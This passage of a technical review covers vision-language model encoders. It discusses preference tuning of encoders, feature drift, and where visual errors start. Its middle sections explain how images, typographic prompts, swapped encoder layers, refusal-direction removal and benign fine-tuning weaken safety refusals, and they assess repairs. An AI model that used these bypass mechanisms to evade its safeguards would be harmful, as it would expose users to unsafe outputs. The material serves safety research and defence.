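To test whether the tuned features are also useful to a language model, the team froze each encoder after Stage 2 and joined it to a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained the new connector on captions, then trained the connector and language model together on 737,000 instruction examples. Because the new language model had not been used in the earlier stages, any advantage had to come from the encoder. The team calls the recipe PIVOT (Preference-Instructed Vision OpTimization) when Stage 2 uses DPO.

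The table gives average scores on the 16 benchmarks. Both tuned columns include Stage 1.

| Encoder | Untouched | Tuned, ending with SFT | Tuned, ending with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP So400m | 50.9 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| SigLIP 2 So400m | 52.4 | 54.6 | 55.6 |
| SigLIP 2 giant | 53.9 | 55.4 | 56.7 |
| CLIP large | 46.3 | Not reported | 49.5 |
| DINOv2 giant | 40.9 | Not reported | 43.6 |
| MAE huge | 36.8 | Not reported | 39.7 |

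The benefit extends to DINOv2 and MAE, which learned from images without captions. The tuned SigLIP 2 So400m also outperformed the untuned giant version, which has 2.5 times as many parameters. The tuning took 18 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

But most of the gain doesn't depend on DPO. SigLIP 2 So400m gained 3.2 points when tuning ended with DPO and 2.2 when it ended with SFT. Stage 1 probably accounts for much of the shared gain, since it used 160 times as many examples as Stage 2. The largest improvement was in reading text and charts, where the score rose from 46.6 to 52.2 with SFT and 53.9 with DPO.

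The test also transfers part of the tuned connector along with the encoder. After an ablation, the team chose to keep the connector's first layer, freeze it, and add one new layer before the language model. An untouched encoder has no tuned connector layer, so comparing it with PIVOT measures the effect of the tuned encoder and that layer together.

The ablation makes it hard to separate the effect of the tuned encoder from that of the reused connector layer. The paper lists SigLIP 2 So400m with PIVOT at 52.4 when none of the tuned connector is reused, the same score as the untouched encoder. The four category scores are also the same, although three of them appear under different headings. The most likely explanation is that someone copied the baseline into the wrong row. In that case, the paper has no result for the tuned encoder alone with this language model. If the row is correct, the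 whole 3.2-point gain depended on the reused layer.

The comparison between SFT and DPO is fairer if both versions kept their own connector layer, but the difference is only 1.0 point. What appears to be the same configuration scores 54.6 in the ablation and 55.6 in the main results, so a one-point difference between single runs is weak evidence. However, DPO led SFT by 1.0 to 1.3 points for all three SigLIP encoders.

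The benefit also shrinks if the encoder is trained with the rest of the new model. With all weights trainable in the final stage, the untouched SigLIP 2 So400m reached 54.5 and the PIVOT version 55.2, a difference of 0.7 points. Ordinary training inside the new model recovered about two thirds of the original gain. PIVOT seems most useful to developers who plan to keep the encoder frozen.

### Whether DPO improves the encoder or does less damage

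The paper's tables don't include probe scores for the original SigLIP 2 encoder or for the encoder at the end of Stage 1. Scores from other work aren't comparable, because the team used only a small subset of ImageNet, and probe accuracy depends heavily on such choices.

The transfer test includes the untouched encoder, but not one that went through Stage 1 alone. If such an encoder would have scored 55.0, then DPO raised its score by 0.6 points and SFT lowered it by 0.4. If it would have scored 55.6, then DPO added nothing and SFT lowered the score by 1.0. Both cases are consistent with the published results.

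The damage explanation is worth taking seriously. The SFT learning rate was five times the DPO rate. By the same rough calculation as before, DPO could change a typical weight by at most about 0.3%, while SFT could change it by about 1.3%. The team tried a range of learning rates for each method but judged them by benchmark answers, and the best rate for answering questions may not be the best for preserving object categories in the encoder.

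SFT can also harm these models. In another experiment, the team changed the Stage 2 data mix so that up to 80% of examples had long answers or special reasoning markers, unlike the mostly short answers of Stage 1. The average benchmark score after SFT fell from 62.2 to 53.2, while the DPO model's score stayed roughly stable. A large advantage for DPO over SFT can therefore mean that SFT made the model worse.

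The best evidence that DPO actually improved the visual features is that ImageNet probe accuracy rose with DPO, but not with SFT, as the team increased Stage 2 from 3,000 to 40,000 preference examples. If DPO only did less damage than SFT, more data should have left accuracy flat or lowered it. The main ImageNet probes included the connector, and if these did too, some of the rise may have come from the connector. DPO still probably improved the visual features somewhat beyond Stage 1, but by an unknown amount.

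The comparison also doesn't isolate which part of DPO helps. DPO learns from the rejected answers as well, so it gets more information from each example. Seeing more answers doesn't explain the benchmark results, since DPO scored 60.4 with 3,000 examples and SFT scored 59.5 with 40,000. The kind of answer matters more. When the team kept only examples whose chosen answer had fewer than 30 words, DPO's average lead fell from 1.9 to 0.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter language model and from 1.7 to 0.5 for the 3-billion one. They suggest that short answers leave less contrast between the chosen and rejected versions. They didn't repeat the encoder probes on these data.

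### Reinforcement learning with a known starting point

A later experiment does include the model before tuning. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO to act in four simulated environments, including the puzzle game Sokoban. They probed the encoder's output at the start and at ten later checkpoints, using small two-layer networks to try to recover facts such as the number of holes in a grid.

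Probe accuracy on the holes stayed between 65.56% and 68.89%, with no upward trend. In Sokoban, where the probe had to count boxes, it stayed between 20.71% and 23.57%. In a card game it was nearly perfect from the beginning, so it had little room to improve. Training Qwen3-VL-4B on the grid task produced the same pattern. The encoder's probe accuracy was 72.22% before training and 71.11% after, while the model's accuracy when asked to count the holes rose from 42.22% to 51.89%. Probe accuracy on the language model's layers improved in both models.

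This is compatible with the GRPO result from Song and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues trained for 150 steps, a tenth as many as Song and colleagues, and tested counting instead of object categories. Their test set for the holes had 180 images, so the whole range from 65.56% to 68.89% is a difference of six images. An improvement of two points, like the one on ImageNet, would be only three or four images and easy to miss.

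The paper also doesn't say whether the encoder was trainable. If it was frozen, its features could not have changed, and the small fluctuations came from fitting the probes. If it was trainable, the result is more informative, but only about these facts. As Zhang and colleagues note, features can change while probe accuracy stays the same.

### Measuring drift in the features

Drift can be measured directly by passing the same images through the old and new encoders. Cosine similarity compares the two vectors for each patch and equals 1 if they point in the same direction. Another common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares whole sets of features. *VLA-Trace* (2026), which tracks robot models through their training stages, gives the linear version:

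$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Z_0^\top Z_1 \rVert_F^2}{\lVert Z_0^\top Z_0 \rVert_F \, \lVert Z_1^\top Z_1 \rVert_F}$$

Each row of $Z_0$ holds the old features for one image, and each row of $Z_1$ holds the new ones. Both matrices have the average subtracted from every column. The double bars are the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the new features are a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the old ones.

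*ALPS* (2026) reports how much a refinement stage unrelated to preferences changed vision encoders' features for 5,000 photographs. For SigLIP 2, the average cosine similarity between patch features before and after refinement was 0.81, and the CKA was 0.74. For CLIP, the figures were 0.77 and 0.59. The DPO experiments include no comparable measurement, so we can't tell whether their encoders changed more or less than this.

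Even a CKA close to 1 would not guarantee that a particular feature had survived, because features that vary a lot across images dominate the measure, whether or not they matter for the answer. For example, an encoder might have two uncorrelated features, the brightness of a room and a trace of a floral pattern, with standard deviations across images of 1 and 0.2. If tuning erases the floral feature completely and leaves brightness unchanged, CKA is still 0.999.

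More drift isn't necessarily worse. *Beyond Encoder Accumulation* (2026) compares the features of a five-encoder model before and after ordinary fine-tuning. For some encoders, the features drifted less on questions the model answered correctly, which suggests that the original features were already adequate. For others, they drifted more on those questions, perhaps because fine-tuning had adapted these encoders to documents and object boundaries. These are correlations across questions, so they don't show that drift made the answers right or wrong.

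Sparse autoencoders allow a finer comparison. They break a network's internal states into many directions, only a few of which are active at once, so an experimenter can check which directions training changed. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) and *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) both use them to compare language models before and after training with images. Neither paper applies the method to a vision encoder or isolates the effect of preference tuning.

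### Robot models that lost visual features

The clearest cases of damage to visual features come from robotics. Developers turn a composite model into a robot controller by training it to output actions, usually by imitating recorded demonstrations. This training is closer to SFT than to preference tuning, but like preference tuning, it trains visual features through a loss on the model's output.

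OpenVLA is a widely studied controller of this kind. In an earlier study, ReVLA, researchers tried to recover scene depth from the features of DINOv2, one of OpenVLA's encoders. According to *MAPS* (2025), the depth maps were nearly uniform, whereas the original encoder's features preserved rich geometry. *VLA-GSE* (2026) describes the same failure and the remedy, which was to move the encoder's weights partway back to their pretrained values.

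Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Blind Your VLA*, fine-tuned OpenVLA on a limited set of robot tasks and found a further drop in linear-probe accuracy on a 100-category version of ImageNet, compared with the checkpoint they started from. Adding a training loss that kept the model's visual features close to those of a separate vision model reversed the decline.

Kachaev and colleagues compared OpenVLA with the composite model it was built from, using tasks that required recognizing colors, traffic signs, weather icons and other symbols. Performance fell in nearly every category except color. They suggest that color recognition held up because color helps a robot pick out objects, while the robot training data contained few traffic signs or weather icons. The scores measure the whole model, so they don't show whether the loss occurred in the encoder. But they suggest that preference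 tuning carries a similar risk. If the preference data never reward a visual distinction, nothing in the objective preserves it except whatever limits the overall size of the change.

### Safety-related features

No published study appears to have tested how well an encoder's features capture hazards, such as a weapon or an exposed electrical wire, before and after preference tuning. The preferences used by Song and colleagues concern the quality of answers to general, scientific and document questions, and their encoder tests cover everyday object categories and scene layout. Their results therefore don't show whether preferences about safety would make hazards easier to recover from the features. General drift measures such as CKA wouldn't show this either, because a hazard that appears in few images could disappear from the features with almost no effect on the score. Testing this would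 require probes for specific hazards, fitted to the original encoder and again after each stage of training.

*Multimodal Model Diffing* does look for features related to safety and tests their effects by removing them, but it does so inside the language model. The nearest work on encoders trains them for safety directly. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) modifies CLIP-like encoders for use in image search, captioning and image generation. Its target for a harmful image $\bar{x}$ is

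$$E(\bar{x}) \approx E_0(c(\bar{x}))$$

where $E_0$ is a frozen copy of the original encoder and $c(\bar{x})$ is the same image with the harmful content removed. The tuned encoder should thus give a harmful picture the features of its harmless counterpart.

This may be what a search engine needs, but it could be a serious problem in an assistant that answers questions about photographs. If the encoder met its target perfectly, a photograph of a child beside an exposed wire might produce the same features as one without the wire, and no language model, however well trained, could warn about the wire.

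## Why safety training depends on the features the connector delivers

A composite model can give unsafe answers even if its encoder preserves all the information about a hazard. Its language model usually learned from text alone to refuse harmful requests, before developers connected it to an encoder. Those refusals depend on the internal states that text produces, and visual tokens can produce different states. A model that refuses a written request may therefore comply when the same request comes with an image, or when the harmful content is in the image itself.

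### How an image weakens a refusal

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, measured how adding an image affects the safety of answers from LLaVA-1.5, which joins a CLIP encoder to the text model Vicuna. They used 1,110 harmful questions, each paired with a harmless photograph that wasn't needed to answer it. The 7-billion-parameter version gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of the questions without the photographs and 61.5% with them.

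The content of the photographs made little difference. The unsafe rate was still 56.9% with a blank image, but only 5.5% when a written caption replaced the photograph. The model could thus receive much the same information about the scene as text and keep refusing. The effect was smaller on a second set of prompts, where adding an image raised the unsafe rate from 12.7% to 21.5%.

The team then compared the language model's hidden states at the last input token, just before the answer begins. States for inputs with an image clustered separately from states for text alone. This doesn't show that the difference causes unsafe answers, since any model that uses an image must have different hidden states when one is present.

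A simplified model shows when such a shift would matter. Suppose the language model refuses whenever a score $r(h) = w \cdot h + b$ is positive, where $h$ is its hidden state and text training has set $w$ and $b$. If an image moves the state by $\delta$, the score becomes

$$r(h + \delta) = r(h) + w \cdot \delta$$

If the written request scores 2 and $w \cdot \delta = -3$, the score falls to −1 and the model complies. A shift at right angles to $w$ has no effect, however large. Real refusals are more complicated than one linear score, but the example suggests the direction of the shift matters as well as its size.

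### Repairs that move the states back

If the shift causes the unsafe answers, undoing it should restore the refusals. Liu and colleagues tested this with a correction that they apply while the model runs, without changing any weights:

$$h^* = h_o + \alpha\,(h_t - h_c)$$

Here $h_o$ is the state with the original image, $h_t$ is the state with text alone, and $h_c$ is the state with a meaningless image. With $\alpha = 1$, the correction subtracts the effect of merely having an image and keeps whatever distinguishes the original image from the meaningless one.

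The correction lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's unsafe rate from 61.5% to 3.2% when the team computed it separately for each question, and to 5.4% with one shared direction. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a general test, fell from 68.0% to about 66%. The drop in the unsafe rate is much better evidence than the clusters, because the team intervened on the states and the answers changed. The model's low unsafe rate on blank images after the correction is less informative, because if the meaningless image is the same blank one, then $h_o = h_c$ and the formula returns the text-only state.

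A more selective repair, ShiftDC, removes only the safety-related part of the shift, which corresponds to cancelling $w \cdot \delta$ in the example. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) reports that models then distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones about as accurately with images as with text alone. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MM-Vet, a test of visual reasoning, fell only from 30.5 to 30.4.

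Developers can also try to prevent the shift when they train the connector. In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between visual and text tokens in a handful of models. Models with a larger gap tended to give more unsafe answers (correlation 0.71). The gap was already present after the stage that trains only the connector.

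So few models make the correlation weak evidence, but the team followed it with an experiment. They added a penalty to the connector's captioning loss:

$$L = L_{\text{caption}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n} \lVert v_a - t_b \rVert^2$$

The $v_a$ are an image's $m$ visual tokens, the $t_b$ are the embeddings of the $n$ text tokens paired with it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this lowered the average unsafe rate over seven tests from 50.4% to 44.8%. The average score on general benchmarks fell from 49.6 to 48.5.

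The penalty helped most on harmful questions paired with ordinary photographs from the web, where the unsafe rate fell from 68.3% to 52.0%. The rate for the same questions as text was 26.1%, so even here the penalty closed less than half of the gap, possibly because it shrinks the whole distance between visual and text tokens, while refusals may depend on only a few directions.

Yang and colleagues also retested the correction from Liu and colleagues and got much weaker results. The average unsafe rate fell only to 45.2%. On FigStep, a test that hides the harmful request in an image of text, the rate rose from 59.0% to 62.8%. This increase is expected because the accompanying words in FigStep are harmless, so moving the model toward its text-only state moves it toward the state that a harmless request produces.

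### When the harmful content is in the image

For such cases, the language model has to connect the visual tokens themselves with danger. In *Risk Awareness Injection*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between Qwen2-VL's visual tokens at every layer and the language model's own embeddings of words for danger, such as "violence" and "illegal".

Similarity was lower when the model complied with a harmful request than when it refused. The difference was slight in the early layers but large by the last layer. Wang and colleagues conclude that the connector places some harmful images too far from the region of danger words, and that the remaining signal fades as it passes through the language model.

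The two groups hardly differed in the early layers, which provide the clearest evidence about the connector. The wide gap in later layers is harder to interpret because the team compared every layer with word embeddings from the input, but later layers transform their states to predict the next word. Low similarity there could mean that the model has lost the danger signal or that it represents the signal differently.

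Their repair strengthens whatever match exists at the input. For a visual token $h_v$ and danger-word embeddings $u_k$, it computes

$$h_v' = h_v + \sum_{k:\,s_k > \tau} s_k\,\frac{u_k}{\lVert u_k \rVert}, \qquad s_k = \cos(h_v, u_k)$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. If a token of length 1 has a similarity of 0.08 to "fraud", for example, the repair raises the similarity to about 0.16. Changing 0.5% to 1% of the visual tokens was enough, and changing more impaired perception without adding much safety.

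The paper reports that the repair lowered LLaVA-1.6-7B's rate of harmful answers on MM-SafetyBench from 49.4% to 3.6%, while its MM-Vet score went from 42.9 to 42.8. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model, the rate of harmful answers fell from 7.5% to zero. MM-Vet doesn't test whether the model now refuses harmless questions, such as one about a kitchen knife.

The MM-SafetyBench results are also hard to trust because they are too uniform. For DeepSeek-VL-7B, the rate after the repair is 15.3% of the original rate, apart from rounding, in every combination of risk category and image type. The rate for ShiftDC, which the paper uses as a comparison, is always 30% of the original. Separate measurements would vary much more than this, so another team needs to confirm the size of the benefit.

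### Changing the features while keeping the model fixed

*Layer-wise Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2025) tested the dependence on features more directly, using harmless images paired with harmful requests. LLaVA-1.5 normally passes the output of the encoder's next-to-last layer to the connector. The team passed features from other layers instead, without changing the image, the request or any of the weights.

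In the paper's examples, the model refused with its normal features but often complied with features from other layers. The safety of LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision also varied with the layer used. However, Liu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 often gives unsafe answers even with its normal features.

The team then trained LLaVA-1.5 with PPO on features from the other layers, using a reward model that favored safe answers. They froze the encoder and connector and trained only low-rank adapters in the language model. On held-out requests, Llama Guard, an automatic safety classifier, classified 50.6% of answers as harmful before this training and 10.5% after.

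One would expect this result if refusals learned with one distribution of features don't fully extend to another. One could test this by running the same safety training on the normal features and then measuring refusals with the other layers. If that worked equally well, the model would have needed more safety training in general, rather than training on those particular features.

### Whether unfamiliar features simply disrupt the model

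A more mundane explanation is that a connector trained on one layer's output may produce near-nonsense when it receives another layer's, which may degrade all of the language model's abilities, including refusal. The table compares safety with accuracy on ordinary questions about images (VQA-v2). The safety columns show results on a separate set of 100 pairs, each with a harmful request and a harmless image.

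| Encoder layers | Ordinary questions correct | Harmful, by Llama Guard | Harmful, by human raters | Harmful after training, by human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 24.8% | 75.4% | 29.5% | 17.5% |
| 9–16 | 47.3% | 70.0% | 55.1% | 20.0% |
| 17–24 | 74.1% | 48.5% | 66.0% | 12.7% |

Disruption explains much of the result for the first eight layers. The model answered only a quarter of ordinary questions correctly, and Bachu and colleagues acknowledge that its answers were sometimes incoherent. Llama Guard rated the outputs from these layers the most harmful, but human raters found them the least harmful. Llama Guard can misclassify nonsense as unsafe, and in one case it gave that label to a single Cyrillic letter.

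The results for the last eight layers are much harder to explain by a loss of general ability, because the model still answered 74.1% of ordinary questions about images correctly. Yet human raters judged 66.0% of its answers to harmful requests harmful. Both figures are averages that include the layer the model normally uses, so some individual layers may have been more disruptive than the averages suggest.

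The effect of training is also evidence that disruption isn't the whole explanation. Training restored refusals without improving the model's understanding of the unfamiliar features. Harmful answers fell sharply, while average accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed, from 48.7% to 48.2%.

The blank-image results support the same conclusion. LLaVA-1.5 was trained on many images and answers questions about them well, but it learned to refuse from text, so visual tokens fall outside its training mainly when it needs to refuse. Visual instruction tuning may add to the problem, because it mostly rewards helpful answers to questions with images and could teach the model to comply whenever an image is present. The experiments don't separate this effect from the effect of the distance between visual and text tokens.

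### Replacing or updating an encoder

A developer who replaces an encoder, tunes it further or adds another route into the language model should therefore repeat the safety tests with images. Text-only tests cannot detect the change, because a language model with the same weights will answer text as before, even if it now complies with requests that come with a photograph.

A new encoder can also make the model safer. Yang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with a version of CLIP trained to produce similar features for clean and deliberately altered versions of an image. The average unsafe rate fell from 50.4% to 43.9%. The benefit extended to ordinary web photographs, where the rate fell from 68.3% to 56.2%.

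Passing on features from a different layer is probably a much larger change than light preference tuning. Developers who replace an encoder also usually retrain the connector, which Bachu and colleagues did not do. Their results justify retesting a model after its encoder changes, but don't show how often a typical update would make it less safe.

### Speech encoders

Models that take in speech raise the same problem, but the safety gap between text and speech varies widely, and adding an encoder does not always create one. *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (2024) found that some early models separated harmful questions from harmless ones less clearly in speech than in text. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026), Phi4 gave more toxic responses to speech, while Qwen2 gave more toxic responses to text. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) found that refusals carried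 over to speech with little loss, and that Gemini models refused harmful requests more often in speech than in text.

The most informative study of where these refusals come from is by Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*. They used 588 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, all in synthetic speech, and measured how strongly a model leaned toward refusing at the first word of its answer:

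$$G = \log \sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in C} e^{z_t}$$

$R$ contains words that typically open a refusal, $C$ contains words that typically open a compliant answer, and $z_t$ is the model's raw score for word $t$. Foo and Lee computed the direction from the average harmless state to the average harmful state at a chosen point in the model, removed the component along that direction from the states, and measured the change in $G$.

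In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the direction at layer 16 of the language model's 28 layers lowered $G$ from 6.85 to −0.25. Refusal openings were together about 940 times as probable as compliant ones before the removal and slightly less probable after it. Removing the corresponding direction at the connector changed $G$ by only −0.013. The model's output still depended on the audio, since setting the encoder's output to zero lowered $G$ by 4.7. In the other four models, the largest effects were also in the language model.

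A direction computed from text requests had 99% as much effect on spoken requests as one computed from speech, so spoken requests seem to reach much the same refusal mechanism as text requests. Layer 8 also separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but removing the direction there changed $G$ by only −0.10. A probe at that layer would therefore have found information that, on its own, had little effect on refusal.

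Part of the effect may reflect phrasing, because the harmless requests came from templates. With more natural harmless requests, the change at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. A lower $G$ also didn't always produce a harmful answer. The intervention turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but none of those from another model, DeSTA2.5. Foo and Lee located the refusals, but they did not replace or retrain an encoder to test how well refusals survive a change in features.

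Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, come closer to testing how refusals depend on the type of input. They froze the audio encoders of three models and trained the language models on harmless questions and answers. For Kimi-Audio, the worst training set raised the rate of harmful answers to spoken requests from 4.6% to 87.1%. General deterioration doesn't explain such increases, because another version of Kimi-Audio gave harmful answers to 65.6% of requests but lost only 5.3 points on a reasoning test.

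The team also trained two of the models on the same questions, presented as either speech or text. Audio Flamingo 3 initially gave harmful answers to 7.7% of spoken requests. Training on speech raised that rate to 20.2%, while training on text lowered it to 2.1%. Qwen2.5-Omni started at 0.2%, and its rate rose to 9.4% after training on speech and 16.4% after training on text.

Roh and colleagues attribute the difference to the connectors. They argue that Audio Flamingo 3's connector places speech far from the text on which the model learned to refuse, so training on speech weakens refusals but training on text does not. In Qwen2.5-Omni, by their account, speech and text are closer together, so either kind of training can weaken the same refusals. This fits the evidence from images, but the two models differ in more than their connectors. A cleaner test would join the same language model to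 the same encoder through two different connectors.

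## Whether visual errors start in the encoder or in the language model

Composite models also make ordinary mistakes about what an image shows. If a model says that floral curtains are white, the floral pattern could have dropped out at any of three points:

- The pattern may be *missing* from the encoder's features, in which case no later component can recover it.
- It may be in the features but *lost* on the way, because the connector or the early layers of the language model discard it.
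- It may be *unused*, meaning that the language model's internal states still contain it but the answer doesn't depend on it.

The way to fix a visual error depends on where it starts. If the encoder's output lacks a detail, the fix requires a better encoder or a sharper image. If the language model ignores a detail that is present, preference tuning can teach it to use that detail, even with the encoder frozen. Tuning might also stop the language model from losing a detail, provided the loss happens in weights that the tuning can change. The connector may also lose details. In Qwen2.5-VL, each visual token holds fewer numbers than the four patch vectors it replaces, so the connector can't preserve every possible difference between images.

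To find where visual errors start, researchers compare the model's answers with what simple probes can recover at earlier points in the model. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) did this for basic visual skills in *Response Wide Shut?*, training probes on features from the encoder, the connector and the language model.

### Reading the answer straight from the encoder

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison in *Hidden in plain sight*. They connected each of four encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, to the language model Vicuna v1.5. According to the paper, joint training changed only the connectors, so each encoder was identical to its standalone version.

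The team chose six tasks that depend on visual perception rather than knowledge. In three of them, the model must choose which of four lettered points in one image corresponds to a point marked in another. For low-level matching, the two images show the same scene in different light or from a different angle. For semantic correspondence, the points mark the same part of two different objects, such as the left legs of two animals. For object affordance, they mark parts with the same function, such as handles. In the other three tasks, the model must choose which of two objects is closer to the camera, which of two pictures matches the style of a third, or which of three or four images shows a different object from the others.

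For the matching tasks, the team could read answers from the encoder without any training. They took the feature vector at each marked point and picked the option whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the reference. They used similar comparisons to match art styles and find the odd object out. Only the depth task required training an extra network on the features.

The table gives accuracy for two of the encoders, first read out directly and then used inside the full model. The blank-image columns give the full model's accuracy when a blank image replaced the real one.

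| Task | DINOv2 alone | Full model | Blank image | CLIP alone | Full model | Blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic correspondence | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Low-level matching | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Object affordance | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| Depth | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Art style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
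| Odd object out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |

Every full model did worse than its own encoder, and often did no better than it did with a blank image. Averaged over the four encoders, the drop ranged from 15 points in semantic correspondence to 45 in low-level matching. The encoders' ranking also changed. DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of the six tasks when read directly, but the model built on it was the best on none. A developer who judged the encoders only by the full models' answers would have been wrong about which one captured the most visual information.

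These results rule out missing details as the main cause of errors in low-level matching, because a simple calculation on DINOv2's features finds the right point four times out of five. But the gap between the columns overstates how much of the encoder's information the language model fails to use. The readout is given the locations of the marked points and only has to compare them. The full model has to find the dots in the image, read their letters, work out that it should compare their surroundings, and then name a letter. It could fail at any of these steps even if the features for the points were perfect.

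Fu and colleagues also repeated the comparison with Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers trained the encoder along with the rest of the model. They did this in case Vicuna had made poor use of visual tokens because nobody had trained it on images. The encoders again generally did better alone, although the team notes that when InternVL's encoder features failed at a task, the full model could not make up for it. All these models are old now, so the size of the gap may no longer be typical.

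### Tuning one component at a time

Poor prompts could also explain the gap. To test this, Fu and colleagues added one, five or ten vectors to the start of the prompt and trained them on 1,000 examples of the task. Accuracy rose only slightly and stopped improving after the first few vectors.

They then tuned the encoder, the connector or the language model separately, in training runs matched for size. On most tasks, tuning the language model raised accuracy the most. It also did the most to correct a bias in the answers. The untuned models favored certain letters, and they favored much the same ones when the image was blank. The team measured this bias with the total variation distance between the model's answers and the correct ones:

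$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

Here $p_k$ is how often the model picks option $k$, and $q_k$ is how often that option is right. If the correct answers are evenly split among four letters and a model always answers A, the distance is 0.75. In semantic correspondence, the distance was 0.337 before tuning. Tuning the language model lowered it to 0.078, while tuning the encoder or the connector raised it to about 0.39. The depth task was an exception, because its distance was only 0.043 before tuning.

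Fu and colleagues conclude that the language model is the bottleneck. That is probably right for most of their tasks, but the experiment's design favors the language model. Five of the six tasks require comparing images, while the depth task uses a single image. The encoder and connector process each image separately, so they cannot learn to compare images. Training them can only make the features easier for the language model to compare.

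The best place to repair a fault isn't always where it started. For example, a tuned language model could learn to work around awkward visual tokens that a better connector would have avoided. The tuning experiment does show that the features from the original encoder and connector were good enough for better answers, since both stayed fixed while the language model improved.

Reinforcement learning gave a similar result in the grid task described earlier, where Qwen3-VL-4B got better at counting holes, but a probe on its encoder did not improve.

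### Looking at the right place and answering wrongly

A model can attend to the right part of an image and still answer incorrectly. Attention lets a token draw on the vectors of other tokens, with weights that researchers can inspect. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used images in which people had marked the region containing the evidence for the answer. In the deeper layers of the language model, that region received more attention than the rest of the image whether or not the model answered correctly.

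Attention weights alone are weak evidence that the language model failed to use a detail the encoder captured. The model can attend strongly to a window even when the vectors there don't encode the pattern on the curtains. The attention map would look the same if the pattern were encoded but went unused.

The intervention in *Seeing but Not Believing* is more convincing. It used the model's own deep-layer attention to pick out the likely evidence, then masked other parts of the image. This improved accuracy in models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families without any training. The mask adds no outside information about the picture, so the original image had already given the model what it needed to answer the questions that masking fixed. The result doesn't show whether masking helped by strengthening the evidence or by removing distractions.

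### When the correct count is in the hidden states

Counting is a good test case because the right answer is a single number that researchers can probe for. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) studied two InternVL2 models and two Qwen3-VL models in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*. They made 4,680 simple images, each with one to nine shapes on a white background, and used photographs from the counting benchmark CountBench.

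The researchers trained three kinds of probe on the language model's state at the last token of the prompt, at every layer. One predicted the true count, another the number the model would give, and the third whether that number would be wrong. For most probe designs, the F1 score for the true count, which combines precision and recall, was above 80%, but the smallest model answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly. Probes for the true count peaked in earlier layers than probes for the model's answer, which peaked near the final layer.

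Every shape is the same size, so the number of shapes closely tracks how much of the image is colored. A probe could partly rely on the colored area to recover the true count, even if the model has not computed a count. This makes the result a less clear case of an unused detail than it appears.

The team therefore intervened on the states. Let $w_c$ be the probe's weights for the count $c$, $y$ the true count and $\hat y$ the model's original answer. They changed the state $v$ at one layer to

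$$v + \alpha\,\mathrm{RMS}(v)\,\frac{w_y - w_{\hat y}}{\lVert w_y - w_{\hat y}\rVert}$$

where $\mathrm{RMS}(v)$ is the root mean square of the state's entries and $\alpha$ sets the strength. In InternVL2-1B, the only model they tested this way, accuracy on the most varied images rose from about 27% to 46%. Random directions of the same length didn't help, and strong ones did harm.

So the direction that the probe found does influence the answer. However, the formula contains $y$, the correct count, which the experimenters supplied. Pushing a state toward "five" should make "five" more likely whether or not the model had represented five objects. A fairer test would push the state toward the number that the probe predicts, which uses only information from the model. Also, when the original answer is correct, the published formula gives no direction to push in, so steering shouldn't change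 it to a wrong one. Yet accuracy fell below its starting point at high steering strengths, so the procedure must have differed somewhat from the formula.

El-Shangiti and colleagues also used their error probes to decide when to tell the model that its answer was definitely wrong and ask again. The largest gain was for InternVL2-4B, from 34.6% to 50.2% on one set of images. Asking again about the same number of randomly chosen images raised accuracy to 45.7%, so the probe accounts for less than a third of that gain. The image was the same both times, so changing the prompt was enough to correct many of the answers. Some of these corrections will be luck, since ruling out one number makes the right one easier to guess.

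The team found that simple probes could recover the count from the vision encoder too, often by its fifth or tenth layer. Probes on the encoder could even predict whether the model would make a mistake. The paper attributes this to crowded images, which look different from sparse ones and also cause more errors. The same effect could inflate the accuracy of the error probes in the language model.

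*DecoyCount* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests how models use visual information without looking inside them. It contains 1,586 real images with decoys that invite a wrong count. The researchers asked about each image neutrally and then with a cue about how to count. The cue raised the accuracy of frontier models by 12.1 to 22.1 points, so on those questions the models could count correctly but didn't do so without the cue. The gain was often larger for more capable models and larger thinking budgets. Still, the models scored below 50% on the benchmark, so even a gain of 22 points would leave more than a quarter of the answers wrong. The remaining errors could involve any of the three faults.

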